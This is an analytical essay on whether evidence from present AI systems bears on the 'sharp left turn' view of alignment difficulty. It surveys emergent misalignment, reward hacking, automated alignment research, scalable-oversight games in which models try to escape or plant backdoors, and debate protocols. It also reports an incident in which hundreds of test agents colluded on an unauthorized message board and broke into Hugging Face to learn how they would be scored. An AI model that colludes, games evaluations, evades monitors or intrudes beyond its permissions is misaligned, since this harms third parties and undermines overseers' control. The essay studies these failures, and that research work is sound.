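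Deciding what to call work is another way to grade it. Soares thinks people water down the term "alignment" when they apply it to local features of present systems that have little to do with the later dangers. Bensinger likewise wanted to reserve it for the problem of AGI, and didn't want the field to conclude that it was making great progress because its image classifiers were behaving well. He compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Reserving the term would make discussions clearer, but researchers who could no longer use it would probably find it harder to get money and prestige.

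The criteria guide funding in at least one documented case, MIRI's support for researchers whose work Soares thinks would help with the hard problem. Soares says he is not asking people to filter strongly on his optimism about particular approaches, which fits the portfolio argument. MIRI can reasonably specialize this way because other funders support other work. If every funder did the same, useful agendas that don't address the hard problem would get no funding, including those that might prevent accidents or help people find a way around that problem.

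The history of relativization shows how a correct necessary condition can become discouraging. Hartmanis and colleagues recall that once someone had found conflicting oracles for an open problem, people generally considered the problem impossible. They quote a 1984 statement that researchers took such oracles as evidence that a solution was beyond the current state of mathematics. Some people even looked for problems that couldn't have conflicting oracles, hoping these would be easier. But the existence of conflicting oracles meant only that solving a problem would require a different kind of method. The results on interactive proofs arrived in 1989.

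Researchers would still be graded without the criteria, because funders have to choose somehow. A commenter on Soares's post worried that the field was building institutions that depend on its work being good and tractable, and a class of experts who seem committed to believing that it is. The commenter thought the field had made very little progress in recent years despite gaining a lot of talent and money. If that is right, visible progress is also a poor basis for grading, and funders who reward it tend to favour people already in the field.

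A funder that followed Soares's argument about the portfolio would consider its grants together. If none supported an attempt on the hard problem, it would look for attempts to fund, but it wouldn't have to reject a good proposal on another subject for failing the criteria. It would still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of work, which depends on how likely the threat is and whether any attempt has a realistic chance of success.

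## Whether present AI systems supply evidence for or against the criteria

How much a funder should spend on the hard problem depends on how likely the sharp left turn is, and present AI systems are the only ones anyone can examine for evidence. Most of them usually follow instructions, and they answer moral questions sensibly. Critics of the criteria think this should make people less worried. Defenders reply that it is very little evidence, because the danger begins with an ability that present systems lack. Both sides have to give a system's bad behaviour the same weight as they give good behaviour.

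### Soares's answer to the charge of unfalsifiability

Soares anticipated the charge in a footnote to his June 2022 post. An imaginary objector asks whether he will keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. Soares answers that he doesn't plan to ignore evidence. He is naming in advance some results that he wouldn't count against his view, partly so that he can refer back to the post when people later demand that he change his mind. For example, he considers it little evidence either way that GPT can learn to answer moral questions as well as it learns to answer any others.

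In another footnote, Soares explains why by comparing chimpanzees with squirrels. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily, but this doesn't make an intellectually enhanced chimpanzee more likely than an enhanced squirrel to get rid of its hunger and eat only to spread its genes. He considers a model's skill with moral dilemmas equally uninformative about its later goals. He also expects that AI systems will improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and that this will give people a false sense of security.

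That forecast could have turned out wrong, since the scores might have steadily worsened as models grew. But people who think alignment is easy also expect the scores to improve, so an improvement is weak evidence about which side is right.

Soares then concedes that, on his model, most of the evidence that could warn people in advance about the nature of the problem is already in, so those who doubt him now will probably still doubt him when it is too late. He calls this an inconvenient property of the model. He says he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the idea of a sharp left turn, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of capability without one. He doesn't say what the thresholds are and only hopes he would recognize them. A full superintelligence that arrived without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to affect what he works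 on.

This partly answers the reader who later asked what would change Soares's mind. The reader suggested smooth growth in learning from prompts, which might count as a step towards the technical understanding Soares mentions. His thresholds are harder for anyone else to use, because without a list of them a critic can't show that AI has passed one he would accept. AI has advanced so far since 2022 that a list written then would have supplied several tests by now.

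Soares's colleague Yudkowsky has counted evidence from a language model against his own view, at least slightly. In a late 2021 conversation that Soares facilitated, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for a view he associated with Dario Amodei, which seemed close to Christiano's. The question was about where capabilities come from, not what a system would use them for. Such evidence is still relevant to the threat claim, which is partly about how capabilities will grow.

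### Byrnes on the ability that models lacked

Byrnes gives a more specific reason why present systems can't settle the dispute. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he describes progress in any field as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that work, and build further ideas on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new outside data. AI systems can do something similar for formal proofs, because a computer program can check each proof. But no such program exists for law, military strategy or moral philosophy. In those fields, people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas hang together, which itself improves with use.

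Byrnes claimed in 2025 that publicly available AI models did not run this whole loop to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but the correction lasted only as long as the conversation, whereas a person who realizes that a belief is wrong can discard it permanently. Byrnes acknowledged that his claim might already be out of date.

He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AI that does run the loop. Such a system keeps giving itself new ideas and options, and so moves further from the conditions it was tested in. He illustrates this with Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as they can. She gives them a taste for sweet food and an aversion to pain, tests them in prehistoric Africa, and is satisfied. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Her tests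 accurately showed how people behaved in Africa, but those people hadn't yet invented any of these things.

Byrnes draws the same lesson about testing AI before its release. He favours it but doesn't think it can give people high confidence. He has seen an enormous amount of human behaviour and can inspect his own mind, yet he is still radically uncertain about what humanity will eventually be like.

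Byrnes also sets out the argument that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. So, on this argument, if people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences will cover many things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI's motivation survives while its ideas and options keep changing. A model that never goes through such changes provides no evidence about whether its motivation would survive them.

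One reader found it reassuring that each generation of models seemed only modestly better than the last. If a model is only ten per cent more capable than its predecessor, the reader argued, methods that worked on the predecessor will probably work on it too, and a turn is unlikely to come without warning. Byrnes answered that making models bigger and learning without outside help are separate kinds of progress. Humans, he said, went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. He thought the arguments on both sides were untested and that evidence from the language models of the time could not settle them.

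But Byrnes would bet on the turn being more gradual than a single training run, and mentions a transition of perhaps a couple of years, which he expects people to waste. During those years, researchers could study systems that ran the loop to some extent and see whether their goals changed as they learned. His argument applies to models that don't run the loop at all. It can also go out of date. A later commenter on Soares's work pointed out that a language model can now save knowledge, strategies and code to a database, which makes learning outside training much easier to imagine. Byrnes's argument applies to the systems of late 2026 only if they still lack the ability he described in 2025.

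Pope, who rejects the comparison with human evolution, considers two ways AI might start to improve very quickly, by contributing to AI research and by seeking out new training data for itself. In a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he says that examples of both already exist, so researchers can assess the risks by experimenting on current systems. Byrnes strongly disagrees about the second process. He thinks an AI could go far beyond human knowledge by reasoning about published data that people have analysed badly, so the number of experiments and training runs it had done would be a poor measure of its progress. If Byrnes is right, experiments on how AI systems gather data would miss much of what he is worried about.

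### One critical try

One can also reply to the defenders while accepting that the decisive test lies in the future. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of switching between two claims. The first is that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be irreversible. The second is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agrees with the first claim and rejects the second. Engineers may have only one attempt to land a probe on a distant moon, for example, but they can still test its engines on Earth.

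Christiano lists some of what researchers can already work with, including small-scale models of alignment failures, standards that nobody can yet meet for understanding the inside of a network, and unanswered theoretical questions. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might change its outward behaviour to look aligned, which would hide every other problem. Christiano answers that researchers can study this deception in advance. They won't see the problems it hides until they solve it, but they can then work on those too.

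Christiano also agrees with much of what the defenders say. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so no one will have to solve it until it is too late. He says people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback for some of the highest-level questions. He thinks this makes the science only somewhat harder, but makes it much harder for institutions to respond well.

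He also doubts that a method will have to cross a wide gap. Developers train AI continuously as it becomes more intelligent, and no foreseeable way of building it requires a sudden transfer from low to high intelligence. He suspects that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, Yudkowsky would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano. This is hard to check because the complaint is that Yudkowsky did not make such predictions.

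Yudkowsky has since said that he doesn't expect theory alone to work either. He thinks that guessing a solution is impossibly hard, even with some safe attempts on weaker systems, and that people should stop and make themselves more intelligent first. In 2023, Soares considered tests in which researchers trick a weak AI into thinking it could take over the world. He argued that however well these tests go, researchers still depend on their conclusions being right the first time a system really could take over. One reviewer of Christiano's essay added that experiments are most valuable when people have a good theory for extrapolating from them, and that alignment badly lacks one.

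All of these replies allow that people can learn something from weak systems. The remaining dispute is over how much the experiments improve the odds on the critical try, which may differ from one part of the threat to another. A commenter on Soares's July post tried to separate the parts. An AI might acquire a goal that differs from the intended one, or it might seize control of whatever produces its reward. The commenter said present systems already provided examples of both problems and asked why the focus should be on AGI. A sudden jump in capability would make an existing bad goal more dangerous but wouldn't create one. The commenter couldn't tell whether Soares meant that learning between training updates might leave people less time to correct a bad goal or that it might be a new source of bad goals.

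### What one model's behaviour should change

Probability makes it possible to say how much a well-behaved model should reassure someone. Let H be the hard-problem view, that capabilities will generalize widely and alignment won't. Let G be the observation that a newly released model behaves well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability a person should assign to H after observing G:

P(H | G) = P(G | H) P(H) / [P(G | H) P(H) + P(G | not H) P(not H)]

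Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.6 for H. She thinks a new model has a 0.9 chance of behaving well if H is true and a 0.99 chance if H is false. These figures are invented, but they fit the idea that most models will behave well before the turn on either view. After one good release, her probability should be

0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.58.

After one bad release, it should instead be

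0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 0.94.

So she isn't reasoning unfairly if a bad model changes her confidence much more than a well-behaved one does. She expected good behaviour whether or not H is true, but bad behaviour is ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Before the release, she thinks there is a 93.6% chance that her confidence will fall slightly and a 6.4% chance that it will rise a lot. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so her expected confidence after the release is still 0.6.

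The small falls add up, though. Each good release multiplies the odds on H by 0.9/0.99, or 10/11. If twenty releases in a row are good, and each is independent evidence, her odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.22, a probability of about 0.18. Someone who accepts these figures and is still at 0.6 after twenty good releases has made a mistake. About 24 good releases cancel the effect of one bad one.

A defender might answer that good behaviour is almost as likely if H is true as if it is false. The table shows what happens if the probability of good behaviour given H is 0.985 instead of 0.9, while the probability given not-H stays at 0.99.

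| What she observes | Probability of H if P(G given H) = 0.9 | Probability of H if P(G given H) = 0.985 |
|---|---|---|
| One good release | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Twenty independent good releases | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| One bad release | 0.94 | 0.69 |

With the new figure, twenty good releases hardly change her confidence, but a bad release also changes it much less than before. If good behaviour were equally likely on both views, bad behaviour would be too, and neither would be evidence. Soares comes close to this position for one kind of result when he says that a model's skill with moral questions is not much evidence "either way".

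### Why the defenders deny independence

The defenders can also resist the fall to 0.18 by denying that the twenty releases are independent. A handful of companies build most of the leading models, using similar methods, and correct many of the same visible faults. If their training reliably produces good behaviour in any system below the turn, the next nineteen good releases add little evidence beyond the first. In the extreme case, all twenty count as one observation and her probability stays at 0.58. If they provide as much evidence as five independent releases, it falls to about 0.48.

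This objection is sensible. Twenty favourable reviews of a restaurant are less impressive if the owner's relatives wrote them all. But the objection also applies to bad behaviour. If ten models misbehave because their developers all used the same faulty training method, the first case should cause alarm, but the other nine should add little. A defender who discounts each good release as a repeat of the last therefore can't count every incident as new confirmation.

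Byrnes's argument suggests the stronger claim that results from before the turn can't settle what happens after it. Anyone who takes this to mean that those results are irrelevant has no reason to cite a deceptive chatbot as a sign of what is coming.

A defender might reply that we can learn more from failures than from successes, because a method that can't keep a weak system honest is unlikely to keep a strong one honest, while a method that works on the weak system may still fail on the strong one. This is a good reason to give failures more weight, and the first set of figures allows for it. But if failures are more likely when H is true, successes must be at least slightly more likely when H is false. A defender who counts failures as evidence for H must therefore also lose a little confidence in H with each success.

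Critics such as Barnett and colleagues, who take the friendliness of today's AI as evidence about its aims, would also have to give weight to serious misbehaviour when it occurs. With the original figures, a person whose confidence in H has fallen to 0.18 because of friendly models should go back up to about 0.69 after a single bad release.

How strongly a result counts as evidence then depends on the probabilities people gave it beforehand. If neither side made a forecast, each can choose probabilities afterwards that make the result look like what it expected.

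### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 on language models they had trained further on examples of computer code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that this training could make a model misaligned on open-ended questions unrelated to code, including questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, because the altered model may still refuse directly harmful requests while giving worse answers to other questions.

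Later researchers produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. They could cause it with a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest change this kind of training can make to a layer of a network.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the misbehaviour varies from question to question. They could predict how aligned models' answers would be after the narrow training from the internal activity that each question produced in the models beforehand. They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for a model that learned it equally well and behaved better on other subjects, but found no strong example.

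A pessimist can take this as evidence that trained good behaviour is shallow, since a small amount of unrelated training can damage it. An optimist can say that models evidently connect good and bad conduct across many subjects, so good behaviour trained in one area might spread just as widely. Both readings are plausible, but neither follows from what Soares had written. In his June post, he predicted that alignment would fail when capabilities leap forward, and these models gained no great new ability. He did not predict that training on bad code would spoil a model's views about society.

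The finding better supports Christiano's 2022 claim that people would be able to learn a lot about alignment from failures before the critical one. Since the first report, researchers have reproduced the failure in other models, found traces of it in their internal activity, and tried ways of preventing it. One method adds a penalty during the narrow training to steer the model away from broad misalignment. This is the ordinary cycle of experiment and repair that Christiano expected, though nobody knows whether the repairs would work in a far more capable system.

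### Models that learned to cheat

In the insecure-code experiments, researchers deliberately gave models bad examples. It would be more worrying if ordinary training could cause the same damage. Developers often train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring, as the simulated cyclist did. This is called reward hacking. If a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks then becomes untrustworthy in general, developers could create misaligned systems without meaning to.

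*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests whether reward hacking leads to misaligned behaviour in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that hacked its rewards and in GPT-4o after further training on records of reward hacking. It compares each model with a version that didn't hack. The paper reports that reward hacking led to some misaligned behaviour, but every model scored 0% on its main test for misalignment.

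Someone who had just read about the insecure code might well have predicted a higher score, so the result is a useful warning against simple extrapolation. It is hard to use against Soares, who expects models to do well on such tests before the turn. Byrnes bases his view of reward hacking on Ev's human beings. He thinks people's inventions, from ice cream to social media, tend to satisfy their innate drives more and more directly as technology improves. But this is a claim about open-ended learners over a long time, and a test on two models that don't learn in this way can't refute it.

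The researchers also examined GPT-4o's internal activity. They had identified a pattern that they associated with a toxic persona. On the main test's questions, this pattern was meaningfully more active in the reward-hacking version, although that version still gave no misaligned answers.

This complicates the probability example, because a release that looks good on a behavioural test may look worse when researchers measure the model's internals. Both the 0.9 and the 0.99 therefore depend on how closely anyone examines the model. A defender of the criteria can say that behavioural tests miss things even in today's models, and a critic can reply that researchers found the difference here because they had another way to look for it. Both need to know whether the extra activity predicts bad behaviour in other circumstances, since a pattern that never affects what a model does would be little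 cause for concern.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Some of the best recent evidence for optimism comes from using AI to improve AI. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied whether AI agents could carry out alignment training themselves. It covered ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

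According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the company's model Claude found methods that improved the scores for all ten alignment failures. The best methods also improved results on tests that Claude hadn't used in its research, and on Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had experimented on.

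On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100, for example, would end at 94 with the automated researchers' method and 68 with the human researchers' method.

Both sides have some claim to have predicted this finding. Christiano wrote in 2022 that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and that Yudkowsky was probably wrong to doubt it. The finding supports Christiano on that point, at least for failures that people can score automatically. Soares predicted that measures of alignment would improve, and here they improved a great deal. But he denied that such improvements address the underlying difficulty, and these experiments don't test whether they do. A researcher in 2022 should have expected large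 gains on measurable failures at some point under either his view or the optimists', so the gains themselves should barely change her probability for H.

The larger models are a modest test of the growth condition, because the methods had to work on models that the agents hadn't used during development. If a method had broken down at twice the original size, that would have been evidence against the optimists' view, but none did. Still, a model 4.7 times as large need not have any new kind of ability, and the transition Byrnes has in mind is to open-ended learning rather than to a larger size.

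*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also argues that AI researchers with the same parameters and training data are likely to make some of the same mistakes, though human researchers share biases too. If people combine many results into one judgement about a system's safety and treat the errors as unrelated, they can reach the wrong conclusion even when no single piece of evidence is wrong. A hundred reassuring studies by copies of one model might deserve little more weight than a few. The tests in this experiment were a partial safeguard because the agents had not used some of them, but anyone who relied on the same agents to judge harder questions would have less to check the agents' answers against.

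### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did and why, and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another research group spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

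The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted several days. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. At least one agent noticed what another was doing, described it as malicious and decided not to participate, in a passage that commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* picked out.

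Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the incident as a major warning shot, possibly the last one people will get. Her surprise suggests that the attack did not follow obviously from what informed people already believed, though some people may have expected it.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company to learn about their own scoring, which seems to fit Soares's claim that capable systems have reasons to get around their developers' restraints. But the system in his OpenMind story behaves well until the change he predicts, whereas OpenAI's agents misbehaved before any such change was apparent. Either the change had already begun in them, or restraints on AI can fail seriously before it happens. The second possibility would give developers more warning than the story suggests and count against his claim that most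 of the advance evidence was available by 2022.

A reader of Cotra's account offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. On this explanation, the agents needn't have had any lasting aim beyond the task. The incident still isn't reassuring, because pursuing useful but unwanted steps is close to what Soares warned about.

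If the person in the probability example counted the incident as one bad release, her probability for H would rise from 0.6 to 0.94. The rise is this large because the original figures gave a bad release only a 1% chance if H is false, which suits someone who thinks alignment is easy. Christiano also doubted that a sharp change was coming, but he expected AI to fail in ways that people could learn from. If her alternative to H is the world Christiano expected, and a bad release has an 8% chance there, the same incident raises her probability only to about 0.65. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence against the belief that AI training already works well than for the sharp left turn.

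To learn more, someone would have to find out what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. If investigators traced the attack to training that had rewarded similar conduct, and OpenAI stopped the behaviour by changing that training, the incident would look like one of the failures Christiano expected people to learn from. If the behaviour had appeared suddenly as the agents became more capable, with nothing in their training to explain it, the incident would be closer to what Soares predicted, although on a much smaller scale.

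METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, far longer than the six days its team had at OpenAI. One commenter on the METR report blamed OpenAI for giving the investigators access on restrictive terms, and wanted a neutral body with powers like those of the agency that investigates American air crashes. Researchers on both sides of the argument about the criteria could use such a body's findings.

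## Whether a method can be tested on systems smarter than its overseers

METR's investigators could still follow much of what OpenAI's agents had done. The growth condition concerns systems that their overseers might not be able to follow at all, and no system is yet that far ahead of people in every respect. But researchers can create a similar gap by weakening the overseer instead of strengthening the system. They can also measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens, or try to prove that oversight works across any gap. This work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges, human or AI, can supervise more capable systems. If it can meet even part of the growth condition, the claim that no present research could satisfy the criteria is too simple.

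### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began the experimental approach with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They expected that people would one day have to supervise AI whose work they couldn't evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. To imitate this, they had a small language model supervise a large one.

The researchers first train the small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They train the large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could have done without the small model's mistakes.

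They report the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (perfectly taught copy's score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the perfectly taught copy 90% and the student 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the copy, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

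Burns and colleagues suggest that a large student model can do better than its teacher because it has already learned the relevant concept, such as whether a film review is favourable, from its general training. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which concept the researchers want, and they can do this even if some of them are wrong.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On a set of 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the teacher. Students usually recovered only about 10% in reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. This was the test closest to existing alignment practice, because developers use such predictions to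 train chatbots. The team concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

Widening the gap had different effects on different tasks. Larger students recovered a larger share on the language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles, where students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. Using a chain of models, each teaching one slightly larger than itself, improved the chess results but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

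Later researchers have tried to explain the effect and close the remaining gap. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several 2025 proofs that students can outperform their teachers in simple kinds of network. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how a larger network uses its existing knowledge when it learns from a smaller one. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in earlier work, students with weak teachers remained behind models trained on correct answers. It proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust, and describes its results as near-lossless.

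These experiments test part of the growth condition, and a method can fail them. Soares asks how to get a property into a system and how to keep it there. Burns and colleagues studied the first question, for cases where the system is already more capable than its overseer. Their student had all its abilities before the teaching began, and they didn't make it more capable afterwards. A closer test would train a student with a weak teacher, make it much more capable through other training, and then check whether it still did what it had learned from the teacher. Researchers could run a small version of this now.

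A defender of the criteria would also object that the student wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A student that understood what its teachers wanted, and was waiting for a chance to do something else, could have given the same answers and received the same PGR. PGR also counts all mistakes equally. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.8 would still get 16% of the answers wrong, and the score wouldn't show whether those were the ones that mattered most.

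Burns and colleagues list two further differences between their experiments and the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy their human supervisors' mistakes more readily than a large model copies a small one's. The student models had also probably seen similar tasks in their general training, in text by people who could do them. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out because no such examples exist. The team began to study this second difference with an image model that had never seen a classification label during its original training. This student still did much better than its weak teacher.

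### How oversight gets worse as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the two systems opponents. They call the overseer the Guard and the system that tries to escape its oversight the Houdini. Many language models played both roles against one another in four games. For each game, the researchers gave every model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess:

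P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A Guard whose opponent is rated 400 points higher wins about 9% of games.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They estimated how much a model's skill in each role rises with its general ability. They expected very weak models to play equally badly and very strong ones to reach a ceiling, just as two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses. In between, they assumed skill would rise in a straight line. A simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern.

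The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points above the original overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards | 51.7% |
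| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that a model has put in a program | Both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Guards | 9.4% |

Debate looks the most promising, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a player choosing at random in the other games would almost never win. The estimates generally fall further as the gap between overseer and system grows.

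These success rates are low even though they assume a favourable arrangement that Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a model stronger still. Dividing a large gap into small steps can help a lot, but every step has to succeed. Four steps with a 90% chance each have about a 66% chance of all succeeding. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game. When a game favours the Houdini over an equally capable overseer, a single step seems to be best, so nesting doesn't help the overseer there.

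The percentages are projections from the fitted lines. They apply to future systems only if both lines stay straight beyond the models tested, without leveling off, if Chatbot Arena measures general ability reasonably well, and if the steps are independent. The steps may not be independent, because a fault that one overseer misses could affect every later step.

Backdoor Code shows how a line's slope could change. Stronger Houdinis did better there mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. They were no better than weaker ones at keeping the Guard from noticing a working fault. Once nearly every model can write a working fault, general ability might therefore help Houdinis much less than it did in this experiment, or stronger Houdinis might start to conceal faults better.

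Engels and colleagues gave their systems an adversary's goal, but only through a prompt. The Houdini in Wargames played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company called OpenMind, the same name as the company in Soares's story. The model that narrated the game repeatedly introduced a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tried to manipulate in 12% of the transcripts. Stronger models were hardly better at playing Houdini, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies. Success at telling such a story is limited evidence about what a system would do if it really wanted to escape.

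The results still help with the growth condition because they give a rate of decline for a stated gap. Anyone can check the projections against new models, but good results could never verify that a method works across every gap.

Such low figures don't particularly support the sharp left turn, though a defender might welcome them. Someone who expects gradual change would also predict that oversight steadily gets worse, and a steady decline would leave developers time to notice. The defender objects to extending the lines, because Soares predicts that the relation between a system's general ability and its behaviour will change, and a line fitted to earlier models would miss that change. A gap of 400 Elo points is also fairly small. On the Elo formula, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11, and they could do so while still understanding its work.

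Engels and colleagues add that even a good success rate may not be enough if people depend on oversight repeatedly. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing irreversibly each year, people would have about a 48% chance of still being in control after seven years.

### A theorem about debate

A proof could cover systems that nobody has built. The most relevant proof concerns AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge. In some versions, one debater breaks a difficult claim into simpler ones, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can check.

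In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, a serious weakness in this method. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but finding the factors would take far too long. Alice breaks her claim into ten, saying that the number has no factor in the first tenth of the possible range, none in the second tenth, and so on. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges a true one, he loses the debate even though he was right that the number isn't prime.

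*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false claim to estimating the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, for which his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and if she hides the fault again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Her reward depends on how far off his estimate is, so hiding the fault earns her very little.

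The rules also reward Alice for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in successive rounds, and a human judgement settles the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, her expected reward is at least some positive amount, however powerful Bob is. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, including a dishonest one, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what she earns by giving correct answers. Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's, but not enormously more if she splits each claim into only a few parts.

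From these results they derive a statement about equilibrium. Alice commits to a strategy, Bob makes nearly the best possible response, and Alice has chosen a strategy that does nearly as well as any other against such responses. In every equilibrium of this kind, under the theorem's other assumptions, the probability that Alice answers a question correctly is greater than

1 − 5ε

Here ε is a small error allowance. If it is 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time.

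The theorem comes closer to the growth condition than the experiments do, because it sets no upper limit on Alice's ability. As she becomes more capable, the human judge doesn't have to, but Bob must improve too, and he must have more computing power than she has. The bound on the size of his strategy includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts into which Alice splits a claim. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists finding protocols that need less computing power as an open problem.

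### What the theorem assumes

The main restriction on Alice's argument is stability, meaning that small errors about the parts mustn't have a large effect on the whole. Suppose she claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Her claim would survive if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be badly flawed. A long mathematical proof isn't stable, because a single false step can ruin it. Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't need stability to show that Bob can resist false ones.

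Alice must also know the correct answer to every smaller claim in her argument, and the human judgements at the end must be right. The theorem allows very few exceptions. With three levels of splitting, a stability parameter of 4 (its value in the drug example) and an ε of 1%, stability may fail on at most about one question in 25,000. The same limit applies to Alice's knowledge of the smaller claims.

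The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revision is dated July 2026. Aaronson wanted alignment researchers to have something that could show them they were wrong, and mathematics served that purpose here. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines another weakness in the first version, which relied on each claim having independent pieces of evidence to obtain stability. The post's author doesn't work on debate and hadn't had the argument checked by anyone who does. The corrected definition allows for claims whose errors are correlated, but someone still has to find arguments that satisfy it.

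The proof shows that a suitable strategy of limited size exists for Bob, but not that training will produce one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy with a procedure that requires knowing the truth at every step, and they point out that nobody can run this procedure.

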